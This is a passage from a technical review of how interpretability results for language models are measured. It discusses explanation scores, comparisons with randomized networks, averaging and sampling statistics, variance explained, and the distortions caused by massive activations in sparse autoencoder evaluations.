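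Some faults don't show up in any single feature's score. One feature in the study fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had a separate feature in the dictionary. The explanation for the "state" feature was accurate, and the problem appeared only when an expert compared the two. Agreement among explainers can also mislead people. One expert read the explainers' shared phrases before reading the texts and later had to reverse three judgments.

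### Networks that have learned nothing

If explanation scores are evidence about what a model has learned, they should be lower for a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on the Pythia family of open language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained dictionaries on each model and on three untrained versions of it. The first had the weights from just before training began. In the second, random numbers with the same mean and variance replaced all the trained weights. The third was like the second but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input. As a control, they also ran the trained model with a new random vector each time a token appeared.

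Llama 3.1 70B wrote and judged explanations for 100 random features from each dictionary. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and untrained versions overlapped across the layers, while the control's scores stayed near chance. The gap between the trained and untrained versions was wider in the smallest models. Anthropic's earlier *Towards monosemanticity* found that explanation scores separated trained from random networks well, but it tested a model with a single layer.

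Some explanations of features in untrained networks deserve their high scores. One feature of a randomized network fires on "vegetables", and an explanation that correctly describes this scores 0.960. Another, from a network before training, fires on "old" and scores 0.971. Such features can exist because a given word always enters the network as the same vector. If the input x is a sum of a few word-like directions, written x = Dz with most entries of z equal to zero, then multiplying by random weights W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not z, so a dictionary can still find one direction per word. The explanations are right about when the features fire, but they aren't evidence that the network learned something.

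Other scores are harder to defend. In a randomized network, one feature fires on the letters "cou", in "couple" and the French "parcourez", yet its explanation is "Polite expressions of gratitude" and its fuzzing score is 0.946. Another fires on "ethel", in names such as Ethel Phelan, and scores 0.937 with an explanation about places where people gather. A judge that used these explanations should have done badly. It may have relied instead on the same letters being marked in text after text, or on a giveaway like the ones Chen later found. Repeating the test with shuffled explanations would have revealed either problem.

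Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the average scores didn't reflect. For each feature, they measured how widely its activation spread across different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, and some features combined a wide spread with a high score, as one would expect of a feature for an abstract concept. In the randomized models, features mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. A high average score therefore cannot establish that dictionaries found something learned, but this doesn't mean that they find nothing in trained models, and Heap and colleagues don't claim that it does.

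*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this comparison into a general statistical test. The title refers to a study from 2009 in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparently responsive brain regions with the standard analysis of the time. To apply the test, a researcher runs the same analysis on the real network and on B randomized ones, and computes

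p = (1 + number of randomized networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

If the trained network has a higher mean explanation score than all 20 randomized networks, p is 1/21, or 0.048. If three of the 20 match or beat it, p is 4/21, or 0.19, and the score is not evidence of learning. For neurons, each extra network only requires explaining and scoring a sample of its neurons. For features, each network also needs its own dictionary, so the test takes much more compute.

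*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows how much the choice of comparison matters, though it tests probes, simple classifiers that read a property of the text from a model's activations, and not explanation scores. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat random guessing at every layer of BERT, an early language model, but the test could not distinguish them at any layer from probes on 100 randomized copies of the model. For parts of speech, it could distinguish them only at the middle layers. Much of the information was already in the words themselves, and probes could still read it after it had passed through random weights. A researcher who wants to know what a particular layer adds can randomize that layer alone. Because these comparisons test different things, any p-value has to be reported with a description of what was randomized.

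### Whether the model uses the component

Even a correct explanation of a component may describe something that doesn't affect the model's output. In 2023, Huang and colleagues were among the first to test OpenAI's neuron explanations for this problem. They took 300 neurons from the roughly 1,700 in GPT-2 XL with simulation scores of at least 0.8, which were the top 0.6% of the model's neurons.

The researchers began with a stricter version of the usual test. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 wrote sentences containing words that fit the explanation, and the researchers checked whether the neuron fired on them. They also collected texts on which the neuron did fire and checked whether the explanation covered them. The neurons fired on 64% of the cases their explanations covered, and the explanations covered 50% of the cases on which the neurons fired. A neuron explained as "days of the week", for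 example, fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Among these neurons, higher simulation scores did not go with better results (the correlation was −0.1). Part of the shortfall arises because this test counted any activation above zero as firing, while OpenAI's score mainly rewards an explanation for predicting strong activations.

The second test changed the neurons' activations. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model continues with 2024. The researchers recorded a neuron's activation on "The year after 2000 is" and inserted it while the model processed the first sentence. If the neuron encodes the year, the answer should change to 2001. They ran similar tests for numbers, verbs, times and places, concepts that cover 27% of the explanations. They also changed increasingly large groups of neurons. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their explanations had about as much effect as neurons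 chosen at random. Numbers were the exception. Neurons chosen because their activity tracked the concept in the test sentences had far more effect, so there were relevant neurons that could not be found from the explanations. They found no task on which changing a single neuron was enough.

These results are for 2023 explanations of an older model's neurons and can't be carried over to current ones. Since then, high scores have again failed to hold up under closer inspection, both for the "belt" feature of Puri and colleagues and for the incoherent features that experts using *DECODE* identified. Later work has also made weak causal effects harder to interpret. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reviews evidence that networks often have several routes to the same output, so components that can stand in for one another are a common problem in practice.

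The same paper gives a minimal example in which an input X is 0 or 1, two components A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. Switching off either component alone changes nothing, but setting A to 1 when X is 0 changes the output from 0 to 1. Here, A's effect appeared when it was given a value from another input, the method Huang and colleagues used. In a large network, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will separate the routes from input to output.

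## Averaging scores over components

Researchers who have checked their scores usually summarize them with one of two numbers. The component average s̄ is the mean score with every component counted equally. The threshold share F(t) is the fraction of components that score at least t:

s̄ = (1/N) Σ s_i,  F(t) = (number of components with s_i ≥ t) / N

Cammarata's 90% for Qwen3-32B is a threshold share with yes-or-no scores. Both formulas divide by N, the number of scored components, which is often much smaller than the total in the layer.

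### Which components count

Besides components that are active too rarely to test, researchers often leave out "dead" features, which never become active on the evaluation texts, and features that fail a filter before scoring.

Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, compared several kinds of dictionary on a small Llama model, each with 16,384 features. They ran 10 million tokens through the model and kept the features that had an activation above 15 and at least four active contexts. Their own dictionary, which uses for each token the layer that matters most to the next-token prediction, had 5,319 such features. A standard TopK dictionary, which uses one fixed layer and keeps only the k largest entries, had 2,916. Zeng and colleagues call these "interpretable features", although they selected them by activations alone, before anyone had tried to interpret them.

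GPT-4o then rated 100 random features from each dictionary on a scale from 1 to 5, according to how consistent their activating texts were. The mean was 4.44 for ScopeSAE and 4.15 for TopK. The 100 features presumably came from the filtered pool, because GPT-4o needs activating texts to give a rating. In that case, 4.44 describes about a third of the dictionary. If the other 11,065 features all deserved the lowest rating, the mean for the whole dictionary would be

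(5,319 × 4.44 + 11,065 × 1) / 16,384 = 2.12

If they all deserved the highest rating, it would be 4.82. The corresponding limits for the TopK dictionary are 1.56 and 4.85, so we can't tell from the ratings alone which dictionary is better as a whole.

The comparison also included a third dictionary, the Crosscoder, which takes input from several layers at once. Its mean rating was 4.16, slightly above TopK's, but only 8.8% of its features were active even once on the evaluation texts, compared with 97.0% for TopK. Judged by their mean ratings alone, the two dictionaries would seem about equally good.

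Whether to count dead features in N depends on the claim. A dead feature adds nothing to the reconstruction of the texts on which it is dead, so it can be left out if the claim is about how well the explanations describe the layer on those texts, but it must be counted if the claim is about how much of the dictionary people can use. Leaving out rare features is harder to justify, because they did contribute to the reconstruction, but too rarely to be tested.

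### Splitting a feature changes the average

A model has a fixed number of neurons, but the number of features depends on how researchers train the dictionary, and one concept can end up with several. Suppose a feature has direction d and activation z. Replace it with two features that share the direction d, one active on half of the original texts and the other on the rest. At every token z₁ + z₂ = z, so

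z₁d + z₂d = zd

The reconstruction, the number of active features at each token, and the model are unchanged, but the component average now counts the concept twice.

If a dictionary has 100 features, of which 50 score 0.9 and 50 score 0.5, the mean score is 0.70 and 50% of the features score at least 0.8. If each feature scoring 0.9 splits into four features with that same score, the mean rises to 0.82 and the share scoring at least 0.8 rises to 80%. If the features scoring 0.5 split this way instead, the mean falls to 0.58 and the share to 20%.

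Real dictionaries contain something close to this, which Zhang and Wang (2026) call feature sharding in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*. In a dictionary for Pythia-160M, one feature fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose" and "'s". They fired at 316 and 57 positions, with only seven in common, yet their directions are similar (their cosine is 0.74, where 1 would mean identical). Zhang and Wang added each direction to the model's activations in 18 prompts where neither feature was active. Both additions raised the probability of the same next word, "aim", by similar amounts, and the two sets of effects had a cosine of 0.94. So the average counts two features, although the model's later layers respond almost as if there were one. About a fifth of all feature pairs with similar directions fired at largely separate positions.

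One remedy is to weight each feature by its share of the total activation, which Zhang and Wang call dominance:

ρ_i(x) = |z_i(x)| / Σ_j |z_j(x)|, averaged over inputs x

When a feature splits as described above, the weights of the pieces add up to the original weight. The weighted mean therefore stays the same if each piece has the same score as the original feature.

Zhang and Wang sorted the features of more than 600 dictionaries into quarters by dominance. For each sampled feature, a judge used the explanation to rank three texts by how strongly they activated the feature. Random guessing would give the correct order one time in six. The judge was correct 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter and 64.1% for the rest. In the median dictionary, features in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active feature.

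For most purposes the difference in scores is small. Even if the most dominant quarter of features accounted for 80% of all activation, weighting by dominance would lower the mean only from 63.5% to 62.3%. But the difference varies a lot between types of dictionary. In BatchTopK dictionaries, a common variant of TopK, the most dominant quarter scored 61.5% and the least dominant 69.9%, whereas two other types showed no significant gap. Zhang and Wang describe dominant features as the ones that contribute most to the model's computation, but dominance measures activation, not effect on the output.

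### What two layers with the same mean can hide

Suppose half the components in one layer have a simulation score of 0.9 and the other half have 0.1, while every component in another layer scores 0.5.

| Summary | Half at 0.9, half at 0.1 | All at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mean squared score | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Share scoring at least 0.8 | 50% | 0% |
| Share scoring at least 0.4 | 50% | 100% |

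The mean squared score is worth computing because the square of a correlation is the share of a component's variance that the predictions account for, once someone has rescaled them to fit. By this measure the first layer is much better explained. The general relation is

mean of r² = (mean of r)² + variance of r

Here the variance of the scores is 0.16 in the first layer and 0 in the second, which accounts for the whole difference. The threshold share is even less stable, because the layer that does better at a cutoff of 0.8 does worse at 0.4. Developers should therefore fix both the weights and the cutoff before they see the scores.

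*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model. In layers 14 to 18 and 30 to 31, the distribution of description scores had two peaks, so the mean score for one of these layers can fall between the peaks, where few neurons score.

Random errors in single scores largely cancel in a mean, but they can bias the share of components that reach a threshold. If every component's true score is 0.70 and the measurement adds normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the mean stays close to 0.70, but about 16% of the components appear to reach 0.8.

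Even without such errors, the share measures only how many components passed the test at the chosen cutoff. Bills and colleagues took a score of 0.8 to mean that, according to GPT-4, the explanation accounts for most of a neuron's strongest activity. OpenAI said that most of the neurons above this cutoff were not very interesting. The explanations for these neurons also held up poorly in the stricter test by Huang and colleagues.

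### How far a sample reaches

Checking components by hand is slow, so a threshold share often comes from a sample. Suppose researchers examine 100 randomly chosen neurons and understand 97. The textbook margin of error, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives a 95% interval from 93.7% to 100.3%, which is impossible at the upper end. Wilson's interval avoids this:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

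With p = 0.97, n = 100 and z = 1.96, it runs from about 91.5% to 99%.

In a large model, this range covers many neurons. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons, and three percent of them is about 13,800. With the interval, the number that researchers would not understand is between about 4,700 and 39,000. A sample of 1,000 neurons with 970 successes narrows this to between about 9,700 and 19,500. The percentage interval depends on the number of neurons in the sample and hardly at all on the size of the model, but each percentage point represents more neurons in a larger model.

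For a mean score, the approximate interval is s̄ ± 1.96 × sd/√n, where sd is the standard deviation of the scores. A difference between two means also has a margin of error. ScopeSAE's mean rating was 4.44, which was 0.19 higher than the runner-up, RouteSAE. If the ratings in each group of 100 had a standard deviation of 0.8, the margin on the difference would be 0.22, so this gap by itself could be due to chance. Zeng and colleagues found ScopeSAE ahead at every sparsity level they tried, which makes a real difference more likely.

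All these intervals require a random sample and apply only to the pool it was drawn from. An interval computed from one hundred features in a middle layer doesn't apply to other layers. The intervals also leave out any error that affects all the scores in the same way.

### Published averages

In the original OpenAI work, the mean score for GPT-2 XL's neurons was about 0.15. In layer 10, which the team studied more closely, it was 0.147. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the mean rose to 0.718 when the team searched that layer for directions that were easy to explain, instead of using its neurons. This shows that a layer with a low neuron average can still contain things that people can describe. However, the search adjusted each direction to raise its score, and the directions it found need not cover everything the layer does.

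Bills and colleagues at OpenAI also applied their method to models of different sizes and found that scores dropped sharply as the studied model grew. They suggested that later layers might be harder to explain. Because they used the same procedure throughout, the drop is reasonable evidence that the method worked less well on larger models, but it doesn't show whether the models or the method caused the problem.

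Choi and colleagues at Transluce got much higher scores on a model about five times the size of GPT-2 XL. For each sign of each neuron, a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o mini proposed 25 descriptions, and the team kept the one with the best simulation score. They also asked a human expert to describe 100 random neurons. On fresh texts, the automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the expert's scored 0.55.

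The expert wrote about three descriptions per neuron, compared with the machine's 25, which probably explains some of the gap. The judge was also better at predicting from machine-written text, because Choi and colleagues had trained it on descriptions from a similar explainer. They therefore repeated the comparison with a larger Llama model that had no such training. The averages fell to 0.38 for the automated descriptions and 0.34 for the expert's. The automated descriptions still scored higher, but changing only the judge had cut their average by more than a third.

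The rise from 0.15 to 0.61 doesn't show how much more interpretable Llama's neurons are than GPT-2's, because the explainer, the judge and the texts also changed. Both averages also come mostly from text that strongly activates the neuron, so they don't measure how well the explanations predict weaker activity.

Research on vision models has come closer to a fair comparison, because one method can cover hundreds of them. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, scored more than 70 million units in 835 image-recognition models. A unit is either a neuron or a channel, which is a group of neurons that apply the same filter across an image. Each unit's explanation is two sets of images rather than a sentence, one set that activates the unit strongly and one that activates it least. A program then predicts which of two new images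 activates the unit more, based on their similarity to these sets. The unit's score is the probability the program assigns to the correct image, averaged over 20 such tasks, and chance is 0.5. For individual units, these scores had a correlation of 0.80 with scores from human participants.

The averages for whole models ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91. The best units scored about the same in every model, and most of the difference between models came from the worst units. In the models whose scores varied most, the distribution had a second peak just above 0.5, made up of units whose images barely helped predict their behavior. Zimmermann and colleagues excluded each model's first and last layers and any unit with constant activation, so the averages don't cover them.

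More accurate models tended to have lower averages, with a correlation of about −0.5. During one model's training, the average rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training images, then declined as accuracy improved. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the model first learns simple detectors for colors and shapes and later replaces them with more complex ones. If they are right, a falling average can mean that a model has learned more, and a developer who optimized for a high average might get a simpler model instead of a better-understood one.

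A later study, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), did not find this relation. It used dictionary features from six vision transformers and analyzed 13,400 responses from 377 people, who had to predict where in an image a feature would fire or describe what it represented. General-purpose models such as CLIP were less interpretable than models of the same size trained on labeled images, but the study found no correlation between interpretability and performance on any benchmark. With six models, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 in absolute value to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The study could easily have missed a true correlation of −0.5, so the two results are compatible.

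### Whether a higher average makes a dictionary more useful

Researchers often use component averages to choose between dictionaries, assuming that features people can explain are also better tools. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption for steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the residual stream while the model writes, to push the text toward the feature's concept. They trained 90 dictionaries, covering three language models, five dictionary types and six sparsity levels.

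The interpretability score of each dictionary was the mean over 100 random features. For each feature, a judge read the explanation and picked out the activating texts from 14 short ones, of which four were activating and ten random. If none of the random texts activates the feature, a judge that picks nothing is right on ten of the 14, or 71%, so these averages start from a high base. To measure steering, another judge rated the model's output from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept (C), relevance to the instruction (I) and fluency (F). The steering score is their harmonic mean:

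3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

and is 0 if any of the three is 0.

The two scores agreed only weakly. Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of dictionaries that both scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, was 0.298 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.42). In a random pair of these dictionaries, the one with the higher average is better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. τ was 0.54 for the sparsest dictionaries and −0.22 for those with about 520 active features per token, though the negative value could be due to chance. Noise may also explain some of the weak agreement, since each average is based on only 100 features.

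Wang and colleagues then selected the features that, when amplified, most changed the model's confidence in its next token. This roughly doubled the steering scores, for example from 0.133 to 0.328 on the smallest Gemma model. The improvement had almost no relation to a dictionary's interpretability (τ = −0.069, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.07). They conclude that the link between interpretability and usefulness disappears among the most effective features. This conclusion goes a little further than the result, because they measured improvement as a percentage of each dictionary's starting score, and the more interpretable dictionaries tended to start higher. But the selection used no explanations and helped far more than picking the dictionary with the better average would have, so someone who wants to steer a model should test the features' effects directly.

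### Reporting an average

A component average supports a claim about a typical component in a stated pool, on stated texts and with a stated judge. With the same judge and the same kind of test items, it can also show that one explainer does better than another on the same components. A threshold share supports a claim about how many components pass a particular test. For either claim, readers need enough detail to see what the single number hides. An invented report on one dictionary might look like this:

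| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Denominator | 16,000 features: 3,000 never active on 10 million tokens, 1,000 too rare to test, 12,000 eligible |
| Sample | 400 eligible features, 100 at random from each quarter by share of activation |
| Mean detection score | 0.77 (95% interval 0.755 to 0.785) |
| Best rule that ignores the explanation | 0.52 |
| Distribution | One feature in ten below 0.55, half at 0.80 or above |
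| Worst group | Most active quarter, mean 0.70 (interval 0.67 to 0.73) |

These results support the claim "about half of the features we could test score at least 0.8", but not the same claim about the whole dictionary, because 4,000 of its 16,000 features have no score. About 6,000 features, or 37.5% of the dictionary, have an explanation that reached 0.8 in a test.

Researchers should choose the groups in advance, and keep them few and large enough that chance differences between them are small. Suppose a model has 32 layers with the same true mean score of 0.70, and researchers sample ten components from each. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the lowest layer will average about 0.57 by chance. With 100 components per layer, the lowest will average about 0.66, so a layer that really is worse will be much easier to recognize.

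## Variance explained

An average over a dictionary's features gives no information about the part of the layer that no feature captures. Researchers measure that part with the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU:

FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

As before, x̂ is the dictionary's reconstruction of the activations x. The mean activation vector is x̄, and E is the average over tokens. Variance explained is 1 − FVU. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for a dictionary that does no better than always returning the mean.

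Since the formula doesn't use explanations, even a dictionary of random directions can reach a perfect value. Suppose a layer has d dimensions, and the dictionary consists of d random directions at right angles to one another, plus their opposites. Every activation vector is exactly the sum of its parts along these directions, so FVU is 0, even though the dictionary is untrained and there is no reason to expect its 2d features to mean anything. Only a limit on the number of active features rules this dictionary out, because about half of its features are active at every token.

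Even with such a limit, good reconstruction doesn't show that a dictionary has found the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. Some directions were active thousands of times as often as others. All four types of dictionary they trained explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

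Dictionaries trained on a Gemma model, whose true features are unknown, explained 79% of the variance when their directions had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting values, compared with 85% after normal training. The restriction still lets directions move towards real features, because a direction can have a cosine of 0.8 with its random start and 0.6 with a real feature. When the directions could not move, variance explained fell to 58%. Learning the directions therefore helps, but 58% is a fairer baseline than 0 for judging how much.

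### A weighted average over directions

The variance-weighted average over a layer's dimensions works just as well over any other set of directions at right angles, such as the principal components. The first, PC1, is the direction along which the activations vary most. If w₁ is PC1's share of the variance, then

FVU_total = w₁ × FVU_PC1 + (1 − w₁) × FVU_content

where FVU_content is the FVU of everything outside PC1. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show how misleading the total can be. They trained TopK dictionaries, with 64 active features per token, on the middle layers of ten language models. PC1 had between about 70% and 99.9% of the variance, and the dictionaries reproduced it almost perfectly. The first term then nearly vanishes, which leaves

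FVU_content / FVU_total ≈ 1 / (1 − w₁)

In GPT-2, PC1 accounts for 96.85% of the variance, so the factor is 1/(1 − 0.9685), or about 32. A total FVU of 0.0044 therefore means a content FVU of about 0.14. The table gives the results for the nine models on which Delisle and Tan measured both.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Variance explained | Variance explained outside PC1 | Content FVU ÷ total FVU |
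|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.89% | 99.96% | 67.0% | 892 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.6% | 85.9% | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.2% | 74.5% | 31 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 99.1% | 77.4% | 26 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 98.7% | 71.6% | 22 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 99.0% | 85.1% | 14 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 98.0% | 88.7% | 5.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 95.3% | 79.2% | 4.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.3% | 78.3% | 3.3 |

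Of the nine dictionaries, the one for Qwen-2.5-7B explains the largest share of the total variance but the smallest share of the variance outside PC1, where it misses 33%. The one for Gemma-2-9B moves from last place to fifth when PC1 is excluded. In Qwen, PC1 alone explains 99.89% of the variance, so the dictionary's 14,336 features add less than a tenth of a percentage point to that.

### Massive activations

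PC1 explains so much of the variance because of massive activations, which are unusually large values in a few dimensions at a few tokens, often the first token of a text. Early feed-forward layers write these values into the residual stream, and attention heads in later layers attend heavily to these tokens.

A small fraction of tokens with very large activations can account for most of the variance. Suppose one token in 100 has a value of 1,000 along some direction and the rest have 0, while the variances in all other directions add up to 100. The variance along that direction is 0.01 × 0.99 × 1,000² = 9,900, or 99% of the total. A dictionary that reproduces this direction perfectly but captures only half of the remaining variance explains 99.5% of the total.

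PC1 still matters to both models' predictions. When Delisle and Tan replaced its value at every token with the average value, Qwen's next-token loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44, and GPT-2's from 3.93 to 4.73. GPT-2's loss hardly rose when they instead used the average for the same token position, so the information GPT-2 uses from PC1 depends mostly on a token's position and very little on what the text is about. A dictionary's features are supposed to capture the content of the text, and the variance explained outside PC1 is more informative about how well they do that.

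### Important features that do not recur

Massive activations also distort rankings of features by importance. Delisle and Tan measured a feature's importance as the rise in next-token loss when they set it to zero in the reconstruction. They retrained the dictionaries from different random starting values and counted a feature as recurring if some feature in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features failed to recur, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. Qwen-2.5-7B and three of the Pythia models gave similar results.

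This is because a dictionary can build PC1 in many ways. One feature can point straight along it, or several can combine so that their sideways parts cancel. Suppose the activation is 1,000 along PC1, and two features point 60 degrees to either side of it. If each has an activation of 1,000, each contributes 500 along PC1, and their sideways parts of +866 and −866 cancel. Any sideways direction works, so each training run can end with a different pair. Removing one of the two features takes away 500 along PC1 and leaves a sideways error of 866 that was never in the model's activations, so the loss rises and the feature looks important.

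To test this explanation, Delisle and Tan removed only the parts of the top 50 features that lie outside PC1. In four models, this caused 88 to 100% as much damage as removing the whole features. The training objective also contributes, because TopK limits how many features are active but not how large their activations are. When a penalty on activation size was added, 95% of GPT-2's top 50 features recurred instead of 6%, and reconstruction quality hardly changed.

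Their main correction is to subtract PC1 before training the dictionary and add it back to the reconstruction. This raised the share of top-50 features that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. Content FVU fell by 34% in Qwen and by 1–5% in the other models. People who already have a dictionary can instead drop from the ranking every feature whose squared cosine with PC1 is at least 0.01. This removes 1–4% of the active features and makes the top 50 about as stable as retraining does.

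The correction also affects explanation scores. For the 100 most important features in Pythia-1.4B, the mean AUC of the explanations rose from 0.55, barely above chance, to 0.73. With the explainer and judge swapped, it rose from 0.67 to 0.74. Scores also rose for GPT-2 and Qwen but fell for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, so the correction doesn't always produce features that are easier to explain. But a developer who weights explanation scores by importance without checking PC1 may give the most weight to features that exist in only one training run.

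The two Gemma models, which have the lowest PC1 shares, show little of this instability. Without correction, 87% of the top 50 features recurred in Gemma-2-2B and 92% in Gemma-2-9B. Many published dictionaries also avoid most of the problem because their developers normalized the activations or left out special tokens. Delisle and Tan found that content FVU is typically only 2 to 5% above total FVU in Gemma Scope (Google DeepMind's dictionaries for Gemma 2), Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, though it is 56% above in one middle layer of Gemma-2-9B. In the newer Gemma Scope 2, content FVU is about twice the total. In Qwen Scope, it is typically 99 times the total on all tokens, but only about 3% higher at the early and middle layers once the 0.8% of tokens with the largest activations are excluded.

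### What lies in the remainder

Even with PC1 handled separately, the dictionaries of Delisle and Tan leave 11 to 28% of the content variance unexplained. Researchers call such a remainder "dark matter". Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction error falls as dictionaries grow, but toward a floor above zero. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted a curve of this kind to one layer of Gemma 2 9B. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, give it as

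FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 × m^(−0.317)

where m is the number of features. The curve gives 0.31 for 16,384 features and 0.22 for a million. No number of features would bring it below 0.186. But the floor is an extrapolation beyond the sizes anyone has trained, and Shi and colleagues stress that nobody has derived it from theory or shown that it holds for other methods.

To learn what the remainder contains, Engels and colleagues tried to predict the error vector x − x̂ from x with a linear function. The average R² over the layer's dimensions was between 0.15 and 0.72, depending on the dictionary. They suspect that the predictable part, which shrank as dictionaries grew, includes features the dictionary has not learned yet. In middle layers, the other, nonlinear part stayed about the same size at a fixed number of active features, but in other layers it seemed to shrink somewhat.

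Engels and colleagues also trained new dictionaries on the two parts. The dictionary for the nonlinear part had a higher FVU (0.59 compared with 0.54), and explanations of its features scored about 5 percentage points lower. This fits their view that the nonlinear part contains fewer features still to be learned. But each part raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to its size, so the nonlinear part is not harmless noise.

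Engels and colleagues describe the linear part as about half of the error, but Shi and colleagues later noted that an average R² over dimensions is not a share of the total error. If one dimension has an error variance of 9 and an R² of 0.2, and another has a variance of 1 and an R² of 0.8, the average R² is 0.5, but a linear function predicts only 26% of the total error. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared Gemma Scope with dictionaries trained only on clinical text. The specialized dictionaries left less error, and a larger share of it was nonlinear. At least some of the error in general-purpose dictionaries is therefore probably ordinary structure that a dictionary trained on a narrower range of texts would have learned.

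Published figures for dark matter don't all measure the same thing, so similar numbers aren't always interchangeable. According to Shi and colleagues, Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in a middle layer, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Anthropic's 39% figure for a different model is the share of paths, weighted by strength, that pass through reconstruction errors.

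### Why the same FVU can do different damage

A small share of the variance can have most of the effect on the output. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues (2026), who split a model's internal vectors for concepts into two parts. One part, built from the directions that most affect which words the model produces, had 6 to 7% of the variance. When the researchers swapped this part for the same part of another concept's vector, the other concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 5%. A dictionary could therefore explain more than 90% of the variance in such vectors and miss the part that matters most for the answer. The experiment used proprietary models, and Shi and colleagues found no replication.

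The damage also depends on where the error occurs. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries on the residual stream and on the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts. FVU was roughly the same at all three places, but replacing the original activations with their reconstructions raised next-token loss more at the residual stream than at the other two.

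Their likely explanation is that a single feed-forward layer adds only a small amount to the stream. Suppose the stream has a variance of 100 and the layer's output has a variance of 4. With an FVU of 0.2, the error in the layer's output has a variance of 0.8, which is less than 1% of the stream's. The same FVU in the stream means an error with a variance of 20, and all later layers receive that error in their input.

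FVU can also make a dictionary look worse than it is. Lieberum and colleagues took dictionaries trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B and applied them to the chat version. The loss rose almost as little as it did with dictionaries trained on the chat version, but the FVU results were less favorable. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that chat training adds features that contribute to the variance but have little influence on the next token.

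### Checks before quoting a figure

The simplest check is to compute the share of variance in the first principal component and report the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) both in total and with that component removed. If the second or third component is also very large, it can be removed in the same way.

Results by token position show whether a few easy tokens account for a high score. Leaving out the first token of each text cuts PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen-2.5-7B the share only falls from 99.9% to 99.7%, because massive activations also occur at later tokens, so researchers have to filter by activation size. Dictionaries also reconstruct the first few tokens of a text unusually well. In Gemma Scope, the reconstruction error starts close to zero and rises quickly, so Engels and colleagues left out the first 200 tokens of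 every text.

The length of the test texts can change the result substantially. Delisle and Tan tested a published dictionary for Pythia-160M on texts of 128 and 2,049 tokens. Variance explained was 97.6% on the short texts and 88.1% on the long ones. The drop came from the first principal component (PC1), whose share of the total variance fell from 88% to 33%. Outside PC1, the dictionary did slightly better on the long texts, explaining 82.2% of the variance compared with 80.6% on the short ones.

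A dictionary should also explain more variance than principal components with the same number of active coefficients. For each token, Delisle and Tan used the 64 largest principal components outside PC1. These explained 64% of the content variance in GPT-2, compared with 86% for the dictionary, and 53% in Qwen-2.5-7B, compared with 68%. Some advantage is expected, because the dictionaries had four times as many directions available.

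For GPT-2, these checks would support the claim that "on WikiText, with 64 active features per token, this dictionary reproduces 86% of the middle layer's variance outside PC1, compared with 64% for principal components." Even perfect explanations of every feature would leave the other 14% of that variance undescribed. Multiplying the 86% by the mean explanation score does not give the share of the layer that people understand, because the features with the worst explanations may account for most of the variance.

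## Replacing activations and measuring what the model loses

When a dictionary misses 14% of a layer's variance, the missing part may be irrelevant to the model's predictions, or it may contain most of what determines the next token. Researchers can find out with a substitution test, in which they replace some of the model's activations and measure how much worse it predicts. They can replace one layer's activations with a dictionary's reconstruction, use values predicted from the written explanations, or replace many layers at once. Each version of the test is harder to pass than the one before it, and passing it is better evidence about the whole model.

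### One layer and its reconstruction

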